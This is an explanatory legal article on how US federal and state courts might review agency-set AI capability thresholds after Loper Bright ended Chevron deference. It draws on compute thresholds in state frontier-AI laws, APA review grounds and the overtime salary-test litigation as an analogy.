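# Judicial review of agency-set AI capability thresholds after Loper Bright

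## What is an AI capability threshold, and how does one come before a court?

An AI capability threshold is the level of capability at which an AI model, or the company developing it, becomes subject to a legal duty. The duty might be to publish a safety plan, report accidents, admit outside auditors or, under some proposals, hold back a release. A legislature can set the threshold itself or leave that to an agency, and a company subject to an agency's threshold can ask a court to set it aside. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and ended Chevron deference, the forty-year-old rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices. No US court appears to have ruled on an AI capability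 threshold, so most predictions about such a case rest on analogy with other technical limits.

### What the lines measure

Lawmakers mostly want to reach a small group of the most advanced systems, often called frontier models, without burdening everyone else. The most common way to do this is to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Developers can estimate the figure before training, and outsiders can check it.

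The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold will miss it. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

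A law can instead refer to measured capability. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill whose final version the governor vetoed, set a compute threshold but also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would be judged by common benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The draft would therefore have still covered such models when better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. But capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and developers generally cannot measure them until they have trained the model.

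Risk is even closer to what lawmakers care about, and even harder to measure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used a definition based on risk. It covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

Developer size is easy to check but shows nothing about the model. SB 53 uses it to distinguish among companies already covered by its compute threshold. Companies whose annual gross revenues, including those of affiliates, exceed $500 million are "large frontier developers" and must meet stricter requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

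Drafters often combine these measures, and the choice between "and" and "or" can greatly change which models are covered. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models that met the compute test *or* the capability test, which widened the law's reach. The final version required 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, so it would have stopped covering models trained with that much compute once their cost fell to $100 million or less.

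### Where the line sits

A statute, an agency's rule or, in effect, an agency's test method may set the threshold number. There may also be no number, only an agency's finding about one model. A challenger has different arguments in each case.

A threshold set by statute is the hardest kind to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which companies usually sue federal agencies, does not apply to Congress or the state legislatures. A developer therefore cannot challenge the threshold on the ground that lawmakers explained 10^26 badly or ignored contrary evidence. It has to argue that the law violates the Constitution or, if it is a state law, that federal law displaces it. Failing that, it can argue about what the statute means, for instance that its own model, properly counted, falls below the threshold.

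Once an agency sets a threshold, a company can challenge it in court by arguing that the statute never gave the agency that power, that the agency skipped the required public notice and comment, or that its reasoning was unsound. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a similar case from outside AI. A federal statute regulates the efficiency of "small electric motors" but defines the term loosely. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule defining the term to cover motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department under Chevron and upheld the rule in 2011. Today a court would first ask whether Congress had given the department power to define the term. If it had not, the court would choose whichever reading it thought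 more faithful to the statute. The Institute for Law & AI expects agencies to lose such cases more often than before.

An agency may also publish a test method that specifies which benchmarks to run, how many attempts to allow, and how hard testers must try to draw out a hidden skill. Changing the method can push a model over the threshold even if the threshold stays the same, since a model that fails a task once may succeed at least once in a hundred tries. A company would argue that the method does not measure what the statute regulates. The two sides would also dispute whether the document is binding. An agency that calls it guidance will argue that there is nothing for the court to review. If the agency applies it as a fixed rule, the company will respond that the agency should have given the public a chance to comment.

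A capability finding is an agency's determination that a particular model or class of models has a stated capability or poses a stated risk. A challenge to such a finding centers on facts. The company will dispute the test results and the inferences drawn from them, and will argue that it had too little chance to see and answer the evidence. Judges defer to agencies more on facts than on the meaning of statutes, which gives the agency an initial advantage, but it still has to defend a specific set of tests against the people who know the model best.

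### A federal challenge, step by step

Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to decide which models can give substantial help in a cyberattack, and the department found that a named model could. No such statute exists, so the steps below are those of an ordinary APA lawsuit, applied by analogy.

A company that wants to challenge a threshold in court first needs a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A request for data or a draft evaluation would fail that test. A finding that triggers duties should pass. The nearest precedent is probably *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), where the Supreme Court did not make a company wait for an enforcement case before challenging an official determination that its land contained federally protected waters. Informal pressure is harder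 to challenge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. An unfavorable assessment under such a scheme may have no legal effect for a court to review. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a newsletter essay from July 2024, warned that officials could steer developers by email, that only the developer would have standing to sue, and that the grounds for a suit were unclear.

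To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and a court can remedy. The developer of the named model would have little trouble showing this. A safety group that thinks the department let a dangerous model through would find it much harder, because it must show harm to itself or its members and not just to the public.

The statute determines which court hears the case. By default, an APA suit begins in a federal district court, but Congress often sends challenges to an agency's rules straight to a court of appeals. If several district courts hear challenges to the same rule, they may adopt different "best" readings of the statute. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) warns that agencies could then be running fragmented programs until the Supreme Court steps in.

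The default deadline for challenging an agency rule is six years from the moment the rule injures the particular plaintiff. The Supreme Court held this in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), in which a truck stop that opened in 2018 joined a suit in 2021 against a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. The Court reversed the lower courts, which had dismissed the case as too late. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore contest a threshold rule from 2028. An older company whose first covered model arrives long after the rule might try the same argument, though the facts of *Corner Post* concerned a newcomer. As Crowell & Moring note, late challengers still have to win on the merits, and earlier rulings upholding the rule will count against them. Congress can also prevent such late challenges by writing into the statute a short deadline that runs from the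 date of the rule.

The court then normally reviews only the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. There is usually no trial and no new expert testimony. A developer that wants a judge to consider its own evaluations must therefore submit them to the agency before it decides, and the agency cannot support a weak finding with tests it ran after being sued.

Section 706 of the APA sets out the grounds on which a court can strike an action down. In the cyberattack case the main ones would work roughly like this:

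- The agency went beyond its statutory power. Perhaps Congress wrote "cyberattack" and the department counted help with writing scam emails. After *Loper Bright* the judge reads the statute without deferring.
- The decision was arbitrary or capricious. This is the deferential test of whether the agency chose reasonably and explained itself reasonably. Ignoring a major test that pointed the other way would be a typical failing.
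- Substantial evidence was missing, meaning the record did not hold enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding. The APA applies this test to decisions made after a formal hearing, and some other statutes extend it.
- The agency skipped a required procedure, such as notice and comment for a rule.
- The action violated a constitutional right, for example by denying the company a fair chance to respond.

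Another ground, which rarely applies, lets the court find the facts anew. Section 706 also allows a court to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, which would matter if Congress ordered yearly updates to a threshold and the agency did not make them.

If the company wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order setting the agency's action aside. Vacating a threshold rule generally frees every developer it covered, while vacating a finding about one model frees only that model. In either case, the agency can try again on a better record. Some courts instead return a flawed decision to the agency to fix and leave it in force meanwhile, weighing the seriousness of the error against the disruption of removing the decision. The APA also lets a court postpone the action's effective date while the case is pending. If the company replaces its models within months, the ruling on postponement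 could matter more to it than the final judgment.

### The thresholds that exist in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier-AI laws that set the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. Only California's law is in force so far. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

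| State | Start of duties | Who can change the lines |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 1, 2026 | The Legislature. The Department of Technology recommends updates every year, the first by January 1, 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | The Legislature. An office in the Department of Financial Services recommends updates from 2028 and can make rules to implement the law |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | The General Assembly. The state's emergency management agency recommends updates from 2029 |

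Statutes set all three numbers, and the agencies advise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that only the California Legislature can adopt a new definition. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor counting operations over testing for capabilities. Capability thresholds in the strict sense also appear in the three laws, but the companies write them. Each large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

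New York comes closest to letting an agency help set the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorizes the new office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That is a weak basis for replacing a number the legislature set, since a regulation can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. However, the count of operations includes any "material modifications" a developer makes to an earlier model, so a rule on what is material could decide whether some models cross 10^26. The first lawsuit over an agency's role in an American AI threshold could well concern such a rule.

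Congress appears to have enacted no statute that expressly lets an agency set an AI capability threshold. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft from the same month would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act has been pending since July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, followed the states' pattern by keeping the 10^26 threshold in the bill and having a federal official recommend changes to key definitions each year. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce make implementing rules, including criteria for when a modification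 to a model is "substantial".

### State courts and deference

*Loper Bright* interprets the APA, which governs federal agencies, so it does not determine how a New York judge should treat a New York agency. Hyperdimensional pointed out within days of the decision that the end of *Chevron* had little bearing on a state AI law like SB 1047, because *Chevron* concerned federal agencies' readings of federal laws.

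Each state has its own rules on how much courts defer to agencies. In California, under *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), judges interpret the statute independently and weigh an agency's reading according to its expertise and consistency, but they defer more to rules made under delegated lawmaking power. New York's highest court held in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980) that judges owe an agency little deference on pure questions of statutory interpretation, but regularly defer on questions that depend on knowledge of operational practices. Illinois courts decide questions of law afresh while giving some weight to the agency's view. On mixed questions, which concern how a legal standard applies to particular facts, they overturn an agency only for clear error, following *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001).

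A New York rule on how to count training operations looks more like operational practice than pure statutory interpretation, so a state court might accept it more readily than a federal court would accept a similar federal rule without clear authority from Congress. The question may rarely come up in California, because the Department of Technology only makes recommendations. A dispute there over whether a model passed 10^26 operations would more likely arise when the attorney general sues for a civil penalty, and the judge would then be interpreting a number set by the Legislature.

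## What did Loper Bright change, and what did it leave in place?

Chevron deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute that the agency administered. The doctrine came from a dispute over the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution but left open whether a source meant one piece of equipment or a whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, so a company could install a polluting unit without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld that interpretation in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and set out a two-step method for reviewing how agencies interpret the statutes they administer.

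At step one, the judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer bound both agency and court. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge thought another reading was better. The agency could also change its reading later. After *Brand X* (2005), it could depart from a court's earlier reading too, unless that court had held that the statute was unambiguous.

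Chevron deference applied mainly to rules made after notice and comment and to formal rulings, and judges withheld it on questions of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court had not deferred under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts continued to. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) therefore expects the change to affect lower courts most. A lawsuit over an AI threshold would start in those courts.

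### Why the Court ended Chevron

The Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. The Court agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron, and it sent the dispute about the observers back to the lower courts.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on Section 706 of the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section sets deferential tests for policy choices and for facts found in formal proceedings. Roberts inferred that if Congress had wanted a deferential test for questions of law, it would have written one. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Section 706 also mentions fresh ("de novo") review in one place, but not for questions of law, so its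 silence about them neither requires deference nor forbids it. In her view, a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law.

Roberts also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress wants the agency to resolve whatever the statute leaves unclear. He wrote that many ambiguities are unintentional and that courts routinely resolve them in cases with no agency involved. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." The government had argued that technical subjects call for expert interpreters. Roberts replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions, with help from the parties and the agency.

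He also objected on practical grounds that judges could not agree on how much ambiguity was enough to trigger deference, and that *Chevron* let agencies switch positions at will. Later research casts doubt on the second objection. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, by Bressman and Stack, calls regulatory "whiplash" overstated. They looked at decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld a regulation at *Chevron*'s step two, and found that agencies rarely reversed course afterwards, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*.

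The Court left earlier rulings that relied on Chevron in place. A holding that a particular agency action was lawful remains a precedent, and its reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overrule it. The decision rests on the APA, not the Constitution, so Congress could in principle restore deference by statute. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron was also unconstitutional, but no other justice joined his opinion.

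### What Congress can still hand to an agency

For AI thresholds, pages 394 and 395 of the opinion may matter more than the overruling itself. The best reading of a statute, Roberts wrote there, may be that Congress gave the agency some discretion. He described several ways in which Congress does this:

- Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. Footnote 5 cites a wage law that exempts workers who provide "companionship services", "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". It also cites a nuclear law under which companies must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. An AI law could use the same form of words for "frontier model" or "dangerous capability".
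- Congress can let an agency "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from an 1825 case. An AI law might require developers to test for certain capabilities and leave the test procedures to an agency.
- Congress can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Footnote 6 cites a provision telling the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary", and another that depends on the "judgment" of the EPA's head about water quality.

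In all these cases the court must still decide whether the Constitution allows the delegation, determine its boundaries, and check that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. That last check applies even when the statute uses flexible words. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which concerned the same power-plant provision, the Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had treated cost as irrelevant to whether regulation was "appropriate".

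Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" by regulation, and the department sets a compute threshold of 10^27 operations. A judge would first decide, without deferring to the department, whether the statute's grant of power to define the term includes the power to set a compute threshold. If it does, the judge would ask whether the department had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice, but not whether 10^27 was the best number.

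If Congress regulated "frontier models" but gave nobody the power to define them, the judge would have to decide what the term means and would uphold the department's number only if it matched the best reading of the statute. That test is awkward to apply to a number, since dictionaries and statutory context can hardly show why the threshold should be 10^27 rather than 10^26. Courts have faced a similar difficulty with minimum salaries in overtime rules, which the next section discusses.

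Delegation also affects how easily a threshold can change. If a statute lets the agency define a term, the agency can revise its definition as models improve, provided it explains why. If a court has settled the term's best meaning, the agency can no longer replace that meaning with another reasonable one, as it often could under Chevron. It would have to persuade the courts to reconsider or ask Congress to amend the statute.

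It is unclear how explicit Congress must be when it delegates power to an agency. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), points out that none of the statutes the Court cited uses "magic words" of delegation. Lower courts have sometimes found delegated power in even less explicit language. In *China Unicom v. FCC* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke, on national security grounds, a Chinese company's authority to provide telecommunications services. The statute let the commission issue such authorizations but did not mention revoking them. The court found that the power to issue them implied the power to revoke them, though another panel might not have. Kagan predicted this kind of trouble, recalling that Justice Antonin Scalia had once defended Chevron because searching each statute for a delegation had caused uncertainty and litigation.

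The Court has since confirmed that judges should still defer to agencies on facts and policy. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a law requiring agencies to prepare a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects. The Court said that judges decide afresh what "detailed" means, but that whether a particular report contains enough detail is mostly a factual matter, on which they should not second-guess the agency excessively (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026, *A New Age Dawns on First Street*). By analogy, an agency's finding that a given model gives substantial help in a cyberattack would also be mostly a factual matter.

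### Respect for an agency's reading

An agency with no delegated power can still try to persuade the judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court weighs an agency's reading of a statute by how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been. *Loper Bright* kept this approach and added that readings issued soon after the statute was enacted, and maintained since, may be especially useful.

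An agency that interpreted a new AI law in its first year and kept to that interpretation would be in a good position in court, but one that revised its reading every year to keep up with new models would lose some of the benefit of consistency, even if it had good reasons for each revision.

Agencies may get more help from page 402, where the Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation may be "especially informative" to the extent that it "rests on factual premises within [the agency's] expertise". An agency might read "help in a cyberattack" to include finding unknown software flaws. If it can show from its own tests that finding the flaw is the hardest part of many attacks, its reading rests partly on something it knows better than the judge does, though the judge may still disagree. The agency has no such advantage if it argues only from grammar or the statute's history.

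Lower courts differ on how much weight to give an agency's interpretation. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, evaluated the statute "under Skidmore", giving the agency's interpretation "due respect". Judge Patrick Bumatay objected when the full court declined to rehear the case. He thought the panel should have asked which reading of the statute was best, but had begun by asking whether the agency's reading deserved respect, which in effect revived Chevron. Mulvey and Pepson agree with him. They expect that courts will eventually respect agency readings only under two old canons of interpretation, which favor readings that are contemporaneous with the statute and consistent over time. Mulvey is not a neutral observer, since he was a lawyer for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, but the Supreme Court's cases since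 that decision give his side some support.

The choice of method does not always change the result. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) describes a Minnesota case about early-release credits in which the judge noted the Bureau of Prisons' experience and adopted its reading. In an immigration case, the Sixth Circuit gave the agency no weight but still upheld its decision.

### Kagan's warning about AI

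Kagan's dissent contains the Supreme Court's best-known remark about AI regulation. She expected courts to "play a commanding role" from then on in questions such as "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that many supposed questions of statutory meaning are really questions of science or policy. Two of her examples, which legal training does not equip a judge to answer, were whether a certain polymer counts as a "protein" under a public health law and how many aircraft may fly over the Grand Canyon under a law calling for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" there.

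The Institute for Law & AI replies that Kagan "probably somewhat overstates" the decision's significance for AI governance. If Congress expressly directs an agency to define a term, *Loper Bright* does not stop the agency from doing so. Executive Order 14110 had directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under the order's reporting requirements. If a statute did the same in similar terms, the institute thinks *Loper Bright* would probably leave the department's authority intact. Cases are harder when an agency claims that Congress gave it the power implicitly.

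The institute's example is the "small electric motor" case described earlier, *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Energy*. The statute told the department to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for such motors, but did not expressly authorize it to write a more detailed definition of them. The case would have gone differently under the two regimes:

| Stage | In 2011, under Chevron | Today, for a new rule |
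|---|---|---|
| Does the statutory definition settle whether motors of 1 to 3 horsepower count? | The court found it ambiguous | A court could well agree, but ambiguity alone no longer helps the department |
| Who resolves the ambiguity? | The department, because the court presumed that Congress wanted this | The court, unless the power to set standards implies a power to define |
| What must the department show? | That its definition was reasonable | That its definition is more faithful to the statute than the manufacturers' |

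The department might still win today if it convinced the court that nobody can set standards for small motors without deciding which motors are small, or that its definition is the better one. The 2011 ruling also remains a precedent for that particular rule. But the institute thinks the argument from implied power is less likely to succeed than the Chevron argument that saved the rule.

The institute applies the same reasoning to AI. If a federal law used the capability test from the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which measured new models against those trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, an agency might want to publish each year how many operations now produce that level of capability. If Congress had not authorized these updates, a developer could challenge each one. Even with authority to update the compute figure, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure if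 compute stopped tracking capability. The institute expects agencies to regulate more cautiously as a result, an effect of Loper Bright that would not show up in a count of court rulings.

Kagan and the institute therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Her warning applies to an AI law that uses broad terms without saying who defines them, while the institute's reply applies to a law that expressly delegates authority to an agency. Which of them proves right about AI depends largely on which kind of law Congress passes.

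### How agencies have fared in court

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) has the best figures from the Chevron era. It examines 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71% of the interpretations. They applied Chevron deference 77% of the time, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often with deference than without it, which implies success rates of roughly 77% and a little over 50%, respectively.

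Deference may not explain the whole gap, because judges did not apply Chevron at random. They tended to withhold it when the agency had used an informal procedure or acted outside its own field, and such agencies may have had weaker cases anyway.

For the first six months after *Loper Bright*, Craig counted 31 decisions against the agency in direct challenges to new rules and only six that fully upheld the rule, a failure rate of 83.8%. But about half of the 31 decisions were temporary orders that blocked a rule while the case continued, and two only sent a rule back for further consideration. Some rules are also counted more than once. Several courts separately blocked the Education Department's rule extending protection against sex discrimination to gender identity, which Craig says "was going down in flames in these courts regardless".

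Other rules failed on grounds that *Loper Bright* did not change. A California judge, for instance, set aside an Agriculture Department rule as arbitrary and capricious, which a court could also have done under *Chevron*. Craig writes that many of the rules would have been vulnerable without *Loper Bright*, though the decision made it easier for judges to overturn them. Her sample includes only cases that cite *Loper Bright*, so it leaves out unchallenged rules and suits in which the decision never came up.

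Agencies did much better outside rulemaking. Courts upheld agency orders, which include permits and enforcement actions, in 54 decisions and found them wholly or partly invalid in 22, a success rate of 71%. Across all civil cases in the sample, the government won 62.8% of the time. Craig suggests that orders mostly reflect the daily administration of a statute, while new rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. If that pattern holds, an agency could more easily defend a capability finding about one model than a new threshold for the whole industry. The comparison is loose, however, because many of the orders concerned immigration, labor disputes and public benefits, and none resembled a finding about an AI model.

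*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) is a longer count that appeared in June 2026, written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favors stronger regulation. The center's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* reports that agencies won 57% of the cases studied, compared with about 70% under Chevron. An agency "won" if the court accepted its reading of its authorizing statute, which usually but not always meant that the rule survived. That 57% is not far above the success rate without deference that Barnett and Walker's numbers imply, roughly as expected if judges now treat all cases as they used to treat those outside Chevron.

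The center sees a significant increase in judicial second-guessing. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the same fall, over the fourteen months after the decision, as a sign that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their authority. Mulvey and Pepson both work for the foundation. The number cannot settle this disagreement because it measures how often agencies lost, not whether they should have lost.

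Comparing win rates across the two periods is also risky because agencies, companies and advocacy groups adjust to the law. An agency that expects less deference may drop its boldest rules, and companies may bring weaker cases because their chances have improved. Both changes would raise the agency's win rate. A new administration changes both the rules under challenge and the people challenging them. A large shift of power to the courts could therefore change the win rate only slightly, and the win rate could fall for reasons other than *Loper Bright*. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published federal appellate cases, likewise warns of many threats to simple inferences from win rates, though it argues that careful analysis of them can still be informative.

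### How large is the change?

Legal scholars disagreed from the start about how much Loper Bright changed. Rachel Barkow called the decision "nothing short of a revolution" in the division of power between judges and agencies, and Laurence Tribe wrote that it "essentially deconstructed the administrative state". But Adrian Vermeule suspected that there was "less to Loper Bright than meets the eye", because courts that would once have deferred to an agency can often find instead that the statute delegates the decision to the agency.

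Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (2025), makes the fullest case that the decision had a small effect. He reads it as an "expressive act" that declared the Court's independence from the executive branch without greatly changing how cases come out. The majority did not name a single case that courts had decided wrongly under Chevron. It kept both delegation and Skidmore respect, and it left open how judges should handle the many disputes that mix law and fact. The decision also gave courts no more expertise or staff, so Desai argues that judges still find technical statutes difficult and still have reason to listen to the agency.

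The drop to 57% is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, though it is far from revolutionary. Cass Sunstein guessed in 2024 that a 3 or 4 percent rise in the rate at which courts invalidate agency actions would be surprisingly small, and a 30 or 40 percent rise shockingly large. If he meant percentage points, the 13-point change in the center's count falls between the two.

Averages may be a poor guide to AI in any case. Sohoni, following Thomas Merrill, expects a great deal to depend on how broadly the Supreme Court defines delegation. If the definition is broad, agencies will recover much of the flexibility they had under Chevron. Craig warns that if courts keep favoring old interpretations over new rules, agencies with no recent statute to rely on may lose almost all ability to apply old statutes to new problems. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under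 a law written before they existed would face that difficulty.

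## Is setting a threshold a question of law, of fact or of policy?

How closely a judge examines a threshold depends on whether the agency set it by interpreting the statute, finding a fact or making a policy choice. Judges review the agency's interpretation of the statute independently, but they review its factual findings and the choices it made under delegated power deferentially. In a lawsuit, the developer will therefore argue that the agency misread the law, and the agency will reply that it made a technical or policy choice that Congress had left to it.

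### A salary test for a type of work

The closest precedent for an AI threshold is probably a long dispute over overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 generally entitles employees to one and a half times their normal pay for work beyond 40 hours a week. It exempts anyone "employed in a bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity" and lets the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those terms by regulation.

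The exemption does not mention salary, but since 1938 the Labor Department has also required a minimum salary, originally $30 a week, before an employer can treat a worker as exempt. The department saw low pay as an easily checked sign that someone was not really an executive, whatever the job title. A compute threshold has a similar role in AI law.

Robert Mayfield, who runs fast-food restaurants in Austin, sued over a 2019 Labor Department rule that raised the minimum salary for the overtime exemption from $455 to $684 a week. He argued that the department had no power to use salary at all, because the exemption concerns people's duties, but he did not claim that $684 was too high. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected his argument in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), less than three months after *Loper Bright*.

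Elrod first had to decide whether the challengers were claiming that the salary test was arbitrary or that it exceeded the department's power. Her court had held in 1966 that the test was not arbitrary, and the department argued that this settled the matter. Elrod disagreed, because the APA treats the two claims as separate grounds for setting a rule aside. The court therefore reviewed the salary test twice, first under a deferential standard and then under an independent one.

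Since Congress had explicitly delegated the power to define the terms, the remaining question was whether a salary test fell within that power. Elrod reasoned that a definition can combine several characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status. Delimiting a term means setting a boundary for it, and a minimum salary does that. "Executive" also suggests a status that usually comes with higher pay, so salary was a reasonable proxy.

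Mayfield also pointed out that Congress had written a minimum salary into a separate exemption for baseball players, and so knew how to require one. Elrod replied that the question was whether the delegated power allowed the department to add a salary requirement, not whether the white-collar exemption already contained one. An AI developer could expect a similar answer if it argued that Congress had mentioned training compute in one section of a law but left it out of another.

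According to Elrod, however, an agency defining a statutory term may not add a characteristic with no rational relationship to the statute. It also may not use a proxy that "frequently yields different results" from the characteristic Congress chose, because that would replace the statute's terms instead of defining them. She did not say how often the results must differ before a proxy is not allowed.

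### How often can a proxy be wrong?

Two months later, the Eastern District of Texas had to answer that question in *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024). A 2024 rule had raised the minimum salary to $844 a week starting in July 2024 and $1,128 starting in January 2025, with automatic updates every three years. The court vacated all of these changes nationwide. It held that the statutory terms concern what employees do, and that the new levels made salary outweigh duties for millions of people.

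The court relied on department data showing that 4.8 million (38%) of the 12.7 million salaried white-collar workers earning less than $1,128 a week had duties that would otherwise make them exempt. From 1958 the department had tried to set the minimum salary so that it excluded no more than about 10% of employees with exempt duties, even in the lowest-paying regions and industries and the smallest towns and firms. The court concluded that the new levels excluded at least three times that share.

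That comparison is doubtful. The court wrote that the rule would remove two of every five employees who meet the duties test, but 38% is the share of workers *below the salary line* who meet it. The department's figures show another 25.3 million workers above the line who meet the test, so the $1,128 level would exclude 4.8 million out of 30.1 million, or about 16%. The same calculation gives roughly 6% for the $844 level and 3% for the old $684 level. These national averages do not prove that $844 complied with the 10% limit, which applied to the lowest-paying places and industries, where the shares would be higher. But by this measure the rule was much closer to past practice than the court suggested.

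The court rejected the automatic updates for a different reason. The statute requires the department to define the terms "from time to time by regulations", following the APA's rulemaking procedures, and a formula would change the minimum salary without public comment or a new review of employees' duties. The court noted that Congress has expressly authorized automatic indexing in other laws. An agency that wanted its AI threshold to rise by formula each year could face the same objection if its statute required a regulation for each change and did not mention indexing.

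The label also affected the remedy. Because the court ruled only that the department had exceeded its power, and did not consider whether the rule was arbitrary, it saw no chance that the department could save the rule by explaining it better. If poor reasoning had been the only fault, the department might have adopted the same numbers again with a stronger explanation.

No appeals court reviewed the decision on its merits. A second Texas judge vacated the rule in December 2024, in *Flint Avenue v. Department of Labor*, and the government appealed both rulings. In April 2025 the Labor Department asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the Texas appeal while the department reviewed the rule, and the parties later agreed to end the litigation, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeals on May 5 and 7, 2026, and the department restored the $684 minimum to its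 regulations on May 15, according to *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (Federal Register, 2026).

*Mayfield* remains the law in the Fifth Circuit. In February 2025, the full court declined to rehear it, according to the law firm Proskauer. An agency can therefore cite an appeals court decision for using a numerical proxy when Congress has let it define a term. But the most detailed ruling on how inaccurate the proxy may be comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges.

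### When law and fact are mixed

Many disputes fall into more than one category. If the parties agree on what a model did in testing but disagree about whether this amounts to "substantial help" with a cyberattack, the dispute is a mixed question of law and fact.

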